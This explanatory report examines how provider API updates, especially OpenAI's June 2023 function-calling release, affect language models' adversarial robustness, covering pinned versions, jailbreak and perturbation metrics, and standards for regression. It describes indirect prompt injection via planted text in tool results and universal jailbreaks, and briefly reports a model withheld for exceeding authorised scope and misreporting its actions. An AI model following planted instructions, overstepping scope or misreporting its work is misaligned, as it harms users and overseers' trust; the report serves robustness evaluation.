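# Function Calling, API Updates and the Adversarial Robustness of Deployed Language Models

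## What an API update changes and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API). A developer's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's servers return the model's reply. Because the model stays on those servers, the provider can change it at any time, and applications that depend on it may then behave differently.

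An update is any change a provider makes to a deployed model or its interface. It may add a feature, allow longer inputs or cut the price. It may also change the model's adversarial robustness, which is how well the model behaves as intended when someone deliberately crafts inputs to make it fail. A regression is a drop in any measured quality, including robustness, from one version to the next. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), a study of successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models, uses "update" more narrowly, for small changes within a version, and calls a change of version an "upgrade", as when gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 replaced gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

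### Model names and pinned versions

Every API request includes a model name and some input, often with developer instructions that take priority over what the end user types. The model name determines how exposed the developer is to updates. In early June 2023, a developer could ask OpenAI for gpt-4 or gpt-4-0314. gpt-4 is a general name that OpenAI points to the model's newest version, while gpt-4-0314 is a pinned version, a dated release that a developer can keep using unchanged until the provider retires it. OpenAI explained in July 2023 that it offers pinning because a new version may do worse on some tasks.

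The model behind a general name can change without any action by the developer. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI announced new versions of its two main models and scheduled the general names to switch to them on 27 June. From that day, an application that requested gpt-4 would get a different model even if its own code had not changed. OpenAI called these "stable model names" at the time, although the models behind them changed. The name gpt-3.5-turbo switched again on 16 February 2024, from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, while Liu and colleagues were running weekly tests on it. Providers still use such names. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the model behind the name chat-latest changed on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026.

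A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a moving alias or a pinned version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is a moving alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is pinned. Anthropic says that pinning fixes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but that the systems around them can still change, including the safety classifiers and the software that routes requests. These changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. OpenAI's guide to generating text advises developers to pin the version they use in production and to build tests they can rerun before switching to another.

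Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated (its retirement has been announced, but it still works) or shut down. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the shutdown date for both gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 was 13 September 2024. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled gpt-4-0613 to follow on 23 October 2026. Nobody can now run a before-and-after test of the June 2023 release through the standard API, so the only evidence on it is what researchers measured while both versions were still running.

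### How a function call works

The main new feature in that release was function calling, also known as tool use, which lets a model output a structured request that outside software then carries out, such as a search or a payment. Each request is known as a tool call and consists of a function name and its arguments. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, illustrates the process with a weather lookup.

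1. The developer describes a function to the model. The description gives a name, get_weather, a sentence on what the function is for, and the arguments it takes, here a location in the form of text. It travels with the user's question, "What is the weather in Paris?"
2. The model writes the arguments. Instead of answering in prose, it returns a tool call that names get_weather and gives Paris as the location.
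3. The developer's software runs the function. It reads the tool call, queries a weather service and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees.
4. The software returns the result to the model, along with the original question and the tool call. The model then writes an ordinary reply for the user: it is 25 degrees in Paris today. If the task needs more information, it can make another tool call instead.

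The model only produces text in a format that the software can read, and the developer's code controls whether a function runs. Step 3 is therefore the natural place for a check, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. In step 4, outside text that neither the user nor the developer wrote enters the conversation.

The function descriptions are also text. OpenAI's servers insert them into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, using a syntax the company has trained the model on.

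### The release of 13 June 2023

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced two models that could do this, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. OpenAI had fine-tuned both, or trained them further on chosen examples, to detect when a user's input called for a function and to write arguments that fit the developer's description. The update also added two API settings, one for providing the function descriptions and one for requesting a specific function.

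The same update also made gpt-3.5-turbo follow the system message more reliably, which OpenAI called steerability. A new variant, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, accepted four times as much text as the standard model, about 20 pages in a single request, at twice the price. OpenAI cut prices by 25 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo's input and by 75 percent for its most popular embeddings model, which turns text into numbers for search and comparison.

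The announcement's list of changes included nothing about robustness. Further down, however, OpenAI reported that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how instructions in untrusted data from a tool's output could make the model perform unintended actions. The company said it was working on the problem and, in the meantime, advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before an application sends an email, posts online or buys something. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *OpenAI*, a note he posted the same day, that this was the known risk of prompt injection, which the company had described without naming.

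OpenAI described gpt-4-0613 as "an updated and improved model with function calling" and did not list the other improvements. If gpt-4-0613 turned out easier or harder to attack than gpt-4-0314, comparing the two versions could not establish whether the function-calling training or something else that changed between March and June caused the difference.

### Five routes from an update to robustness

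An API update can alter robustness by changing the model's weights, the text that can reach the model, what the model can output or do, what the caller can force it to do, or the filters around it. The June 2023 release changed all of these except, as far as OpenAI disclosed, the filters.

Changes to a model's weights are the least visible part of an API update. The same weights produce the model's tool calls, its refusals and its answers to garbled questions, so training aimed at one of these behaviours can improve or worsen the others. Outsiders can detect these side effects only by testing the model.

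More text can reach a model when its provider lengthens the permitted input or connects the model to tools. If a model reads only what its user types, hostile text can come only from that user, but once it also reads search results, anyone who can publish a web page can put text in front of it. An update can also change how the provider prepares inputs. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how it encoded images for two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names stayed the same, and the company recommended that developers who send images rerun their evaluations.

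The actions a model can take affect how harmful a failure is more than how likely it is. An attack that succeeds one time in fifty against a chatbot produces some unwanted text. If the same model is then allowed to send email or make purchases, the attack causes unwanted emails or purchases. This is worse for the user, even though the model's weights and the attack's measured success rate haven't changed.

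An API update can give callers more control over a model's behaviour, as the 2023 setting for requesting a specific function did. In *OpenAI function calling*, a lesson from the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, the instructor forces a weather call in response to a message unrelated to weather, and the model makes up a location, San Francisco. The demonstration is harmless, but a model normally declines a request by replying in words, and a caller who forces a tool call removes that option. Updates can also reduce callers' control. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it dropped support for custom temperature (a setting for how random the model's wording is) and log probabilities (numerical scores for the candidate words). It presented both changes as migration considerations, not as safety measures.

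Filters are separate programs that inspect requests and replies. GPT-6 Astra launched with one that checks agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. A better filter can lower the rate at which attacks succeed even if the model itself is no harder to fool. A tester who has only API access sees the combined result of the model and its filters. Since providers can change filters without changing the model's name, two tests of the same pinned version, run months apart, may be tests of different systems.

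### Three kinds of robustness

Researchers use the word robustness for several different properties, and a result about one need not hold for another.

The oldest line of work tests classifiers on altered inputs. A model that labels a film review as positive should still do so after someone introduces a typo or swaps a word for a synonym. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead altered the instructions that tell a model what task to perform. Algorithms that search for the most damaging changes generated 4,788 altered instructions across eight tasks, from sentiment analysis to mathematics. Word substitutions lowered scores the most, by an average of 31 percent with one method and 33 percent with the other.

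The damage ranged from 8 percent for GPT-4 to 69 percent for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4's figure may be too low, because running the search against it directly would have cost too much and the team instead reused instructions optimised against ChatGPT. They also say that they aimed to simulate ordinary users' mistakes, not to mount real attacks, so their results are as much about reliability as about security. More recently, *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how scores change under altered inputs on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and finds that Claude Opus 4.5 is more robust on most of them, but not all, when it writes out its reasoning first.

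A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Testers check whether the model complies, since there is no correct label as there is in classification. A model that refused every request would resist jailbreaks perfectly, a problem that classification does not have. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, therefore treats a high refusal rate as good for harmful requests but as a defect, which it calls over-defensiveness, for harmless ones. Testers can learn little about an update from a jailbreak score unless they also check harmless requests.

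In both of these cases, the hostile text normally arrives through the user's or developer's own input. In indirect prompt injection, the problem behind OpenAI's 2023 warning, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or tool result, redirect the model. For example, a user may ask about the weather in good faith while a third party has planted text in the weather service's reply. Refusal training offers no obvious protection, since the planted instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email. The model's error is following an instruction from the wrong person. A test has to record whether the model carried out the planted instruction and, separately, whether it finished the user's task.

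### The measures and their arithmetic

Liu and colleagues give each model version two scores, a clean score on ordinary inputs and a score under attack on adversarial versions of them. Higher is better for both. In classification, both scores are accuracies. For jailbreaks, both are refusal rates, and GPT-4 judges whether a reply is harmful. The clean score for jailbreaks covers forbidden questions asked plainly, and the score under attack covers similar questions in jailbreak form.

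The performance drop rate, which Zhu and colleagues introduced, combines the two:

performance drop rate = (clean score − score under attack) / clean score

A rate of 0 means the attack made no difference, and a rate of 1 means it reduced the score to zero. The rate is negative when the attack raises the score. On one of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4 did slightly better with the altered instructions than with the originals, for a rate of −0.03.

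The measure is a ratio, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to judge an update. Suppose an update makes a hypothetical model worse at sorting customer messages into complaints and praise.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score under attack | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Performance drop rate | (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25 | (0.60 − 0.48) / 0.60 = 0.20 |

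The drop rate has improved from 0.25 to 0.20, although the model now does worse on both ordinary and adversarial messages, because its clean score fell by a larger proportion than its score under attack. The drop rate can also make a model look less robust when it has not got worse. If the update had raised the clean score from 0.80 to 0.90 and left the score under attack at 0.60, the drop rate would have risen from 0.25 to 0.33. Liu and colleagues found that some versions with low drop rates scored badly on both counts, and they conclude that the drop rate "cannot be the sole metric for evaluation". Readers need at least the two scores, from which they can calculate the drop rate.

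The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. For classification, *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong under attack. This version has the same weakness as the drop rate. For example, if the invented model receives 100 messages and the attack never corrects a mistake by accident, the attack spoils 20 of 80 correct answers before the update and 12 of 60 after it. The attack success rate falls from 0.25 to 0.20, as the drop rate does.

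Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published jailbreak success rates usually give the share of goals an attacker reached, but studies allow very different numbers of tries per goal. In one published comparison they examine, one method scored 0.89 by taking the best of 392 responses to each request, while another scored 0.31 with a single response. Retries alone can produce a gap of that size. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. Success rates for two versions of a model are therefore comparable only if the tester allowed the same number of tries on each.

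The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in a widely used set, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. On a set like that, an update that made a model more willing to answer harmless questions would show up as a loss of robustness.

Someone or something must also decide whether each attack worked, and this judge is often another language model that makes mistakes of its own. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a study can expect to report is

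measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose that attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems. A judge that recognises 90 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of the failures on the first system will report a success rate of 60 percent. If the same judge recognises 76 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failures on the second, it will report 46 percent, even though its overall accuracy is 80 percent in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which an earlier team found that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. An update that changes only how a model words its refusals could similarly change the measured attack success rate without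 changing the true rate.

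## Four views of what an update owes its users

If a new model version calls functions well but attacks on it succeed slightly more often, some people will think the provider has broken a promise, and others will find the tradeoff acceptable. Even perfect measurements of the old and new versions would not settle whether the provider had treated its users fairly, because people disagree about what it owed them. They hold four main views.

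- The improvement standard: each update should make the model more robust.
- The no-regression standard: an update may leave robustness unchanged but must not lower it.
- The stated-purpose standard: users should judge an update by what it set out to do, provided that the provider discloses side effects and users can avoid them.
- The fixed-threshold standard: an updated model must be robust enough for what it can now do, however its predecessor scored.

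Few researchers or companies hold one of these positions in pure form, and some combine two.

### The improvement standard

Liu and colleagues come closest to stating this view. They wrote that a developer "must consider the adversarial perturbations when training or fine-tuning the model". Adversarial perturbations are deliberate changes to an input that make a model fail. They also expected old attacks to become somewhat less effective without special effort, because inputs crafted to fool one model often don't work on another. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did not meet their expectations.

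The argument for this view starts from the fact that once researchers publish an attack, only the provider can train the model on examples of it, because the weights sit on the provider's servers. The natural time to do this is when the provider is retraining the model anyway. Attack techniques also accumulate, so a model exactly as robust as last year's is less safe in practice.

Providers can now automate part of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that it can fix their weaknesses before wider deployment. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too high for the tests to measure much further improvement. To meet the improvement standard, a provider would therefore need to find harder tests.

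Liu and colleagues also proposed a test for calling a new version better. Its clean score and its score under attack must both rise, and its performance drop rate must fall. These conditions are not independent, because

score under attack = clean score × (1 − performance drop rate)

The test requires the clean score to rise and the drop rate to fall, so the score under attack must rise by a larger proportion than the clean score.

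An update can fail this test even if it helps everyone. Suppose an update raises a model's clean score from 0.80 to 0.90 and its score under attack from 0.60 to 0.66. Both scores improve, but the drop rate rises from 0.25 to about 0.27. To pass, the update would have needed a score under attack above 0.675.

A defender can reply that Liu and colleagues offered the test as a condition for declaring a new version superior, not for releasing it. The provider could then ship this update but could not advertise it as more robust. That seems right, but it weakens the standard as a duty. The standard would require only that a provider take known attacks into account when retraining a model. Liu and colleagues' own wording has the same limit, since it refers to "training or fine-tuning".

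### The no-regression standard

The case for this view rests on consent. A developer chooses a model, often after testing it, and builds an application that depends on how it behaves. If the provider then replaces that model with one that is easier to attack, the developer and the application's users carry a risk they never agreed to. On this view, the provider has a duty not to give them something worse than they chose, though it may have no duty to give them something better.

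Automatic switching, like OpenAI's in June 2023, strengthens the argument. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scheduled a similar switch to begin in January 2025 for GPT-3.5 deployments set to update automatically. But developers can consent to changes to different degrees. OpenAI tells developers that it will regularly change the model behind the name chat-latest, and recommends a different model family for production. A developer who builds a product on chat-latest anyway has accepted some instability. Developers have a stronger complaint when a model's name doesn't indicate that the model will change.

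Users can also rely on an old version in ways its provider did not foresee. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o to its ChatGPT app after some paying subscribers said they needed more time to move uses such as creative ideation to another model. Their complaint, though unrelated to attacks, shows that a newer model may not be an acceptable substitute for people who have organised their work around the older one.

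Among researchers, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, give the no-regression idea its most exact form. They work on image classifiers, and their starting point is that averages hide individual losses. A malware detector may catch more malicious files overall after an update and still let through one that the old detector stopped. They call such a case a negative flip. A robustness negative flip is the adversarial version, in which the old model withstood every attack the testers could find on a given item and the new model does not:

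robustness negative flip rate = items that only the old model withstands / all items tested

Suppose an old classifier withstands attack on 60 of 100 images and its replacement on 70. The replacement may have become robust on 18 images and lost robustness on 8, for a flip rate of 8 percent, and anyone who depended on those 8 is worse off. Angioni and colleagues rerun the attack search against each version, because an attack that fails on the old model might have a close variant that works on the new one, and replaying only the old attacks would miss it.

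They also propose a training method for this, which penalises a model for errors on adversarial inputs, for departing from an already trained and more robust model, and for departing from the old model on inputs that the old model handled correctly. The weights on the three penalties add up to one, so placing more emphasis on preserving the old model's successes leaves less for the other two goals. In their experiments, the method produced fewer flips than competing methods but did not eliminate them.

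The same pattern appears in language models, at least for ordinary accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers five updates within model families, plus the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. Average accuracy could rise while answers to some questions got worse, and no single signal, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse. A provider therefore can't easily identify and protect the users who will be worse off before an update.

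If a single flip from a correct output to an incorrect one counted as a breach, hardly any update would be permissible. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) uses a similarly strict definition to study models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. It counts a regression whenever the old model matched the human label exactly and the new one doesn't. All six model families showed substantial churn. Going back to the old version after a successful upgrade could cause more regressions than the upgrade had, so a provider bound by this rule couldn't undo an update either.

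The best reply is to compare versions more loosely, by the outcomes they choose. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, tracks the share of requests on which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering rather than escalating to a person. A difference is a reason to inspect the request, but it is not necessarily a failure, since the new outcome may be better. The framework calls for testing each update on a fixed set of requests, to show what has changed, and on a fresh set, to show how the new version handles unfamiliar inputs.

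Even then, someone has to decide which requests belong together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on the company's standard safeguard evaluations as broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. But the new model improved in long conversations about biological weapons and regressed in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. The update therefore roughly meets a no-regression standard overall, but not in every category. People who hold this view need to say which standard they mean. The consent argument supports judging by category, because a developer whose product attracts would-be stalkers gains nothing from better handling of biology.

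Comparison with a predecessor helped to stop a release in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of whether it stayed within authorised scope and reported the actions it had taken. These evaluations tested alignment and involved no attacker, but the same reasoning would apply to attacks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also argues for regression tests of agents' safety, after finding that violations fell in five of nine successor models and rose in the other four.

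### The stated-purpose standard

OpenAI stated its position on 20 July 2023, in a note added to the announcement of the June update. It wrote that its top priority with new versions was to make them "smarter across the board", and listed instruction following, factual accuracy and refusal behaviour among its targets. It said it looked at many evaluation metrics before deciding on a release and that most had improved, but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It gave this as the reason for letting developers pin a version. It also acknowledged that its evaluation methods weren't perfect and invited developers to contribute tests.

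The note expresses only part of the stated-purpose standard, because a company that aims to improve everything, including refusals, isn't asking customers to judge it on function calling alone. But in the note OpenAI also warned of side effects and offered a way to avoid them, the two provisos that make the standard plausible.

A fuller argument is that training changes many behaviours at once, and no provider can test them all, so almost any update will make some of them worse. Which losses matter depends on the application. A firm that sorts internal documents may care little about jailbreaks, while one that runs a public chatbot may care a great deal. The developer knows which losses matter for its application, and the provider doesn't. If the provider says what has changed and keeps the old version available, each developer can choose the version that suits its application, and nobody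 has to forgo a useful feature because of a weakness that affects someone else.

In practice, disclosure has become more specific since 2023. OpenAI's warning that year did not name the tasks that might suffer, and it appeared 23 days after the general names had switched, although the original announcement had invited developers to compare the versions themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety card for an October 2026 update to two existing models, has separate parts on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

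In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) criticize providers for release notes that describe broad improvements and rarely disclose regressions. They also point to unintended changes, which no provider would announce, such as three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. One of these faults misrouted up to 16 percent of requests. In their own small trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the result.

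The second proviso, that users can avoid side effects, depends on how long pinned versions last. OpenAI had planned to retire gpt-4-0314 on 13 September 2023, three months after announcing its replacement. In the July note, it extended the date to at least June 2024 in response to customer feedback. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, the model remained available for more than two years and nine months after its replacement appeared, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for fifteen months. These periods are generous by the standards of the field, and they gave developers who disliked the June 2023 models ample time to test later ones. But every pinned version eventually expired, and its users then had to accept a newer model, whatever that model's weaknesses.

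Notice periods matter more as retirements speed up. OpenAI promises six months' notice, with exceptions only for safety or compliance, but on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. There was a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum about a shutdown "without required notice". Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model running past its shutdown date, so avoiding a shutdown depends partly on budget.

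Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that no supplier can run every old version forever, and that developers need enough time to test a replacement and choose among several. Retirement also removes old models whose weaknesses attackers know well. If they are right, the standard should be "avoidable for long enough to migrate", and the length of notice becomes part of what the provider owes.

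A more serious problem is that pinning lets the developer choose a version, while the people who use the developer's application usually don't know which version they are talking to. Jailbreaks make this worse, because the person choosing the version may be the attacker. If a provider discloses that one of its available models is easier to misuse, would-be attackers can select that model, and the people they harm can't change that choice. The stated-purpose standard therefore suits risks that fall on whoever chooses the version, such as a drop in the quality of a company's own output, but is poorly suited to misuse.

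### The fixed-threshold standard

All three positions so far rely to some extent on the old model, either as a baseline or as a fallback. That reliance becomes a problem when the old model could not do what the new one can. A version without function calling never received a weather service's reply, so there is no record of it resisting instructions planted in one. Comparing the two versions' chat refusals would leave out this new risk.

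The alternative is to ask whether the updated model is robust enough for its current abilities. One argument for this view is that the harm an attacker can do depends on what the model can do today. Another is that the victim of an attack is no better off if last year's model was equally weak.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI apply this reasoning to jailbreaks. Their minimum standard for models that could help someone build weapons of mass casualty or carry out cyberattacks is that no known or easily discovered form of a listed set of jailbreaks should reliably get the model to provide such help. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75 percent of the test requests in at least one of five areas of risk. They justify the standard as feasible because several developers already run publicly described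 defences that meet it.

Their results show how comparing a model with its predecessor can mislead. Expert-guided testing found 385 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 across five areas, with similar or greater numbers than in Grok 4.3 in four of them. In the fifth, biological risks, the number fell from ten to zero, which on its own would make the update look like a success. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It would be odd to fault the newer Claude and GPT models for showing no improvement on this test.

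Developers' own policies contain a similar idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable mitigations are in place. These commitments depend on what the model can do, regardless of how the previous version scored. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Claude Opus 5.5, saying it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities. The same document also compares the model with its predecessor at length, so Anthropic evidently sees no conflict between judging a model by its capabilities and comparing it with the previous version.

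Timm and colleagues accept that the right threshold for robustness is hard to define, and they claim only to have set a minimum. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but one that misses it lacks defences that competitors already have. This is a sensible way to begin, though it ties the threshold to what the industry has achieved and not directly to how much harm is tolerable. The threshold is "fixed" in that it does not depend on the previous model, but they plan to revise it as attacks and capabilities develop.

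There is also disagreement over who should set the threshold. When GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's explanation that the model had fallen short of a bar, in effect a threshold, along with the comparison with its predecessor. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Chishti and colleagues, who are concerned with ordinary business software, would have the customer set the threshold. They propose that a developer write down minimum requirements for each category of risk and refuse any update that misses one. A coding assistant, for example, might need a 95 percent pass rate on database tasks and no security violations. They admit that they set the thresholds in their own trial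 by intuition, and that strict ones cause false alarms while lenient ones let serious faults through.

A threshold also allows an update to make a model much less robust, provided the model stays above the minimum. Suppose a model must withstand at least 90 percent of a set of attacks, and an update lowers its rate from 99 percent to 91. The update passes, even though successful attacks have risen from 1 in 100 to 9 in 100. A developer who chose the model for its 99 percent rate has a legitimate complaint, which the no-regression standard is meant to address. The two views are more compatible than their advocates' examples suggest, because a threshold protects people from models that were never good enough, and a no-regression rule protects those who relied on a model that exceeded the minimum.

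### Three test cases

The four standards lead to different judgments about a price cut that does not change the model, an update that keeps every chat refusal but adds a payment tool, and an update that makes a model more robust but much less useful.

| Standard | Price cut | Payment tool | More robust, less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Fails, unless the standard covers only retraining | Fails unless robustness rises | Passes on robustness alone |
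| No-regression | Passes | Passes on refusals, but payments have no baseline | Passes on robustness, fails if usefulness counts |
| Stated-purpose | Passes | Passes if payments work and users know the risk and can avoid it | Depends on the announced purpose |
| Fixed-threshold | Same verdict as before the cut | Depends on a new test of payments | Passes if above the threshold |

If every update had to improve robustness, a provider could not lower its prices without also retraining the model. That would be absurd, so the improvement standard has to exclude changes such as price cuts.

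A lower price, however, lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. When OpenAI cut GPT-3.5's input price by 25 percent in 2023, a fixed budget bought a third more input. If input were an attacker's only cost and each independent attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, a budget that had paid for 100 attempts would now pay for 133, and the chance of at least one success would rise from about 63 to about 74 percent. The model would be as robust as before on any given attempt, but a tester who measures robustness by the cost of breaking a model could record a decline. Anyone using a fixed threshold in dollars would have to account for the price change, but would not need to if the threshold were a success rate per attempt.

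The views differ most on the payment tool. The update leaves chat refusals intact, so it passes a no-regression test that covers only refusals. The test's defenders could widen it to cover everything an attacker can achieve, but then almost any new ability would count as a regression, because the old model could not lose anyone's money. The stated-purpose standard handles the case fairly well, since a developer who doesn't want the model to make payments can leave the tool out. OpenAI also left protection to developers in 2023, when it warned them about tool outputs and advised them to confirm purchases. But the application's users must still trust that the developer took the advice.

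Only the fixed-threshold standard requires testing the payment tool. If planted instructions take effect in 1 of every 200 conversations that contain them, and 10,000 conversations contain them, the new tool could allow up to 50 unauthorised payments. A rate that was tolerable for a chatbot may therefore be far too high now. The threshold can apply to the whole application, so a developer could meet it by adding a confirmation step without changing the model.

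The third case shows that a measure of robustness needs a measure of usefulness beside it. Liu and colleagues' three-part test includes one for classification, since a version whose clean score falls cannot pass, but not for jailbreaks, where the clean score is itself a refusal rate. A model that refused every request would score 1 on both measures, with a drop rate of 0, and could pass the test despite being useless.

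Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index designed to avoid this. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques, and it gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. Real decisions tend to be less stark than the test case. For example, Anthropic described its wider safety margin for Claude Opus 5.5 as temporary while it worked to make its classifiers flag harmless requests less often. A user who accepts the fixed-threshold standard could regard this as a reasonable tradeoff for the model's new abilities. A user who holds that updates must not make anything worse could object if the margin blocked work that the previous model allowed.

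### The facts on which the views depend

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give to consent or to people outside the contract, and much of the rest is about facts.

- Did the June 2023 update make OpenAI's models easier to attack? If not, it violated neither the no-regression standard nor anyone's reliance, whatever one thinks of the July note.
- How often have later versions been less robust than their predecessors? If regressions are common, a general warning that some tasks may get worse tells developers very little, and they need specific figures.
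- Does training a model to use tools weaken its refusals, and do refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls? If they carry over fully, chat scores are a reasonable guide to how a model with a payment tool will treat a harmful request from its user. If they don't, such a model needs its own test.
- How easily can outsiders redirect a model through tool results, and how much do safeguards around the model help? The answer determines whether a disclosed risk is one that developers can really avoid.
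- Do other changes, such as longer inputs and fine-tuning, affect robustness as well? If they do, providers can't reserve robustness tests for major new models.
- Does greater robustness cost usefulness? If it does, the improvement standard makes every user pay at every update, including those who face no attackers. If it doesn't, providers lose their best excuse for standing still.

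## Whether the 2023 function-calling update made GPT models less robust

When OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with function calling in June 2023, it kept the March versions running, so researchers could treat the release as a natural experiment and test both versions on the same inputs. They found no large loss of robustness. On altered classification tasks, the June version of GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the March version in some settings and slightly better in others, and jailbreaks worked on it about as often as before. GPT-4 became much better at resisting one popular jailbreak. But the researchers didn't give the models any tools in these robustness tests, and OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the results what effect function calling itself had.

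### Altered questions and instructions

Liu and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in the first version of their study, from August 2023. Later versions leave out the earlier model. They gave both models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive or whether two questions meant the same thing. Each query contained an instruction and a question, and some also contained a few worked examples. The team altered the instruction, the question or both, and calculated the performance drop rate, the proportion of a model's score on unaltered queries that it loses under attack.

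Most of these alterations were not tailored to GPT-3.5. The altered questions came from AdvGLUE, an existing set of adversarial test questions. The altered instructions came from algorithms that searched for changes that misled three other language models, T5, UL2 and Vicuna. Running such a search on GPT-3.5 would have taken weeks of paid queries. An attacker who tailored inputs to either version might therefore have done more damage than these results show.

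| What the team altered | Worked examples in the query | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No | 0.098 | 0.139 |
| Question | Yes | 0.093 | 0.072 |
| Instruction | No | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Instruction | Yes | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Both | Yes | 0.119 | 0.108 |

These are average drop rates, so lower is better. The last three rows average the results for the three source models, and the two rows for altered instructions cover five of the study's ten datasets.

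The first row is the clearest sign of a decline. With altered questions and no worked examples, the June version lost about 14 percent of its clean score on average, and the March version about 10 percent. In the other rows the June version did slightly better. There were exceptions within these averages, such as the June version's higher drop rate across all ten datasets when the team used worked examples and instructions altered with UL2.

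The averages also hide large differences between datasets. In the second row, the drop rate on film reviews rose from 0.325 to 0.363. It fell from 0.186 to 0.078 on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, and rose from −0.038 to 0.040 on a similar test. If the five datasets are treated as a random sample, the average change of −0.021 has a standard error of about 0.036, so the apparent improvement could easily be noise. The increase in the first row is also based on only five datasets and needs similar caution.

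When the attack was on the instruction, adding worked examples helped far more than switching versions. The examples cut the March version's drop rate from 0.138 to 0.013, presumably because a model can work out the task from them even if the instruction is garbled.

### Where the drop rate misleads

In the study, the June version had a drop rate of −5.537 on QQP with altered instructions and no worked examples. QQP is a dataset of paired questions that the model must label as equivalent or not. This drop rate implies that the score under attack was about 6.5 times the clean score. Since no score can exceed 1, the clean score must have been about 0.15 or less.

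Random guessing between two labels would score about 0.5. A score of 0.15 suggests that the model was answering in a form that didn't count, or consistently choosing the wrong label, and that the altered instruction happened to fix this. The result is not evidence of extraordinary robustness. The drop rate is calculated by dividing by the clean score, so when that score is close to zero, a single result can pull the whole average below zero. On the other datasets in that group, the drop rate averaged about 0.11 for both versions.

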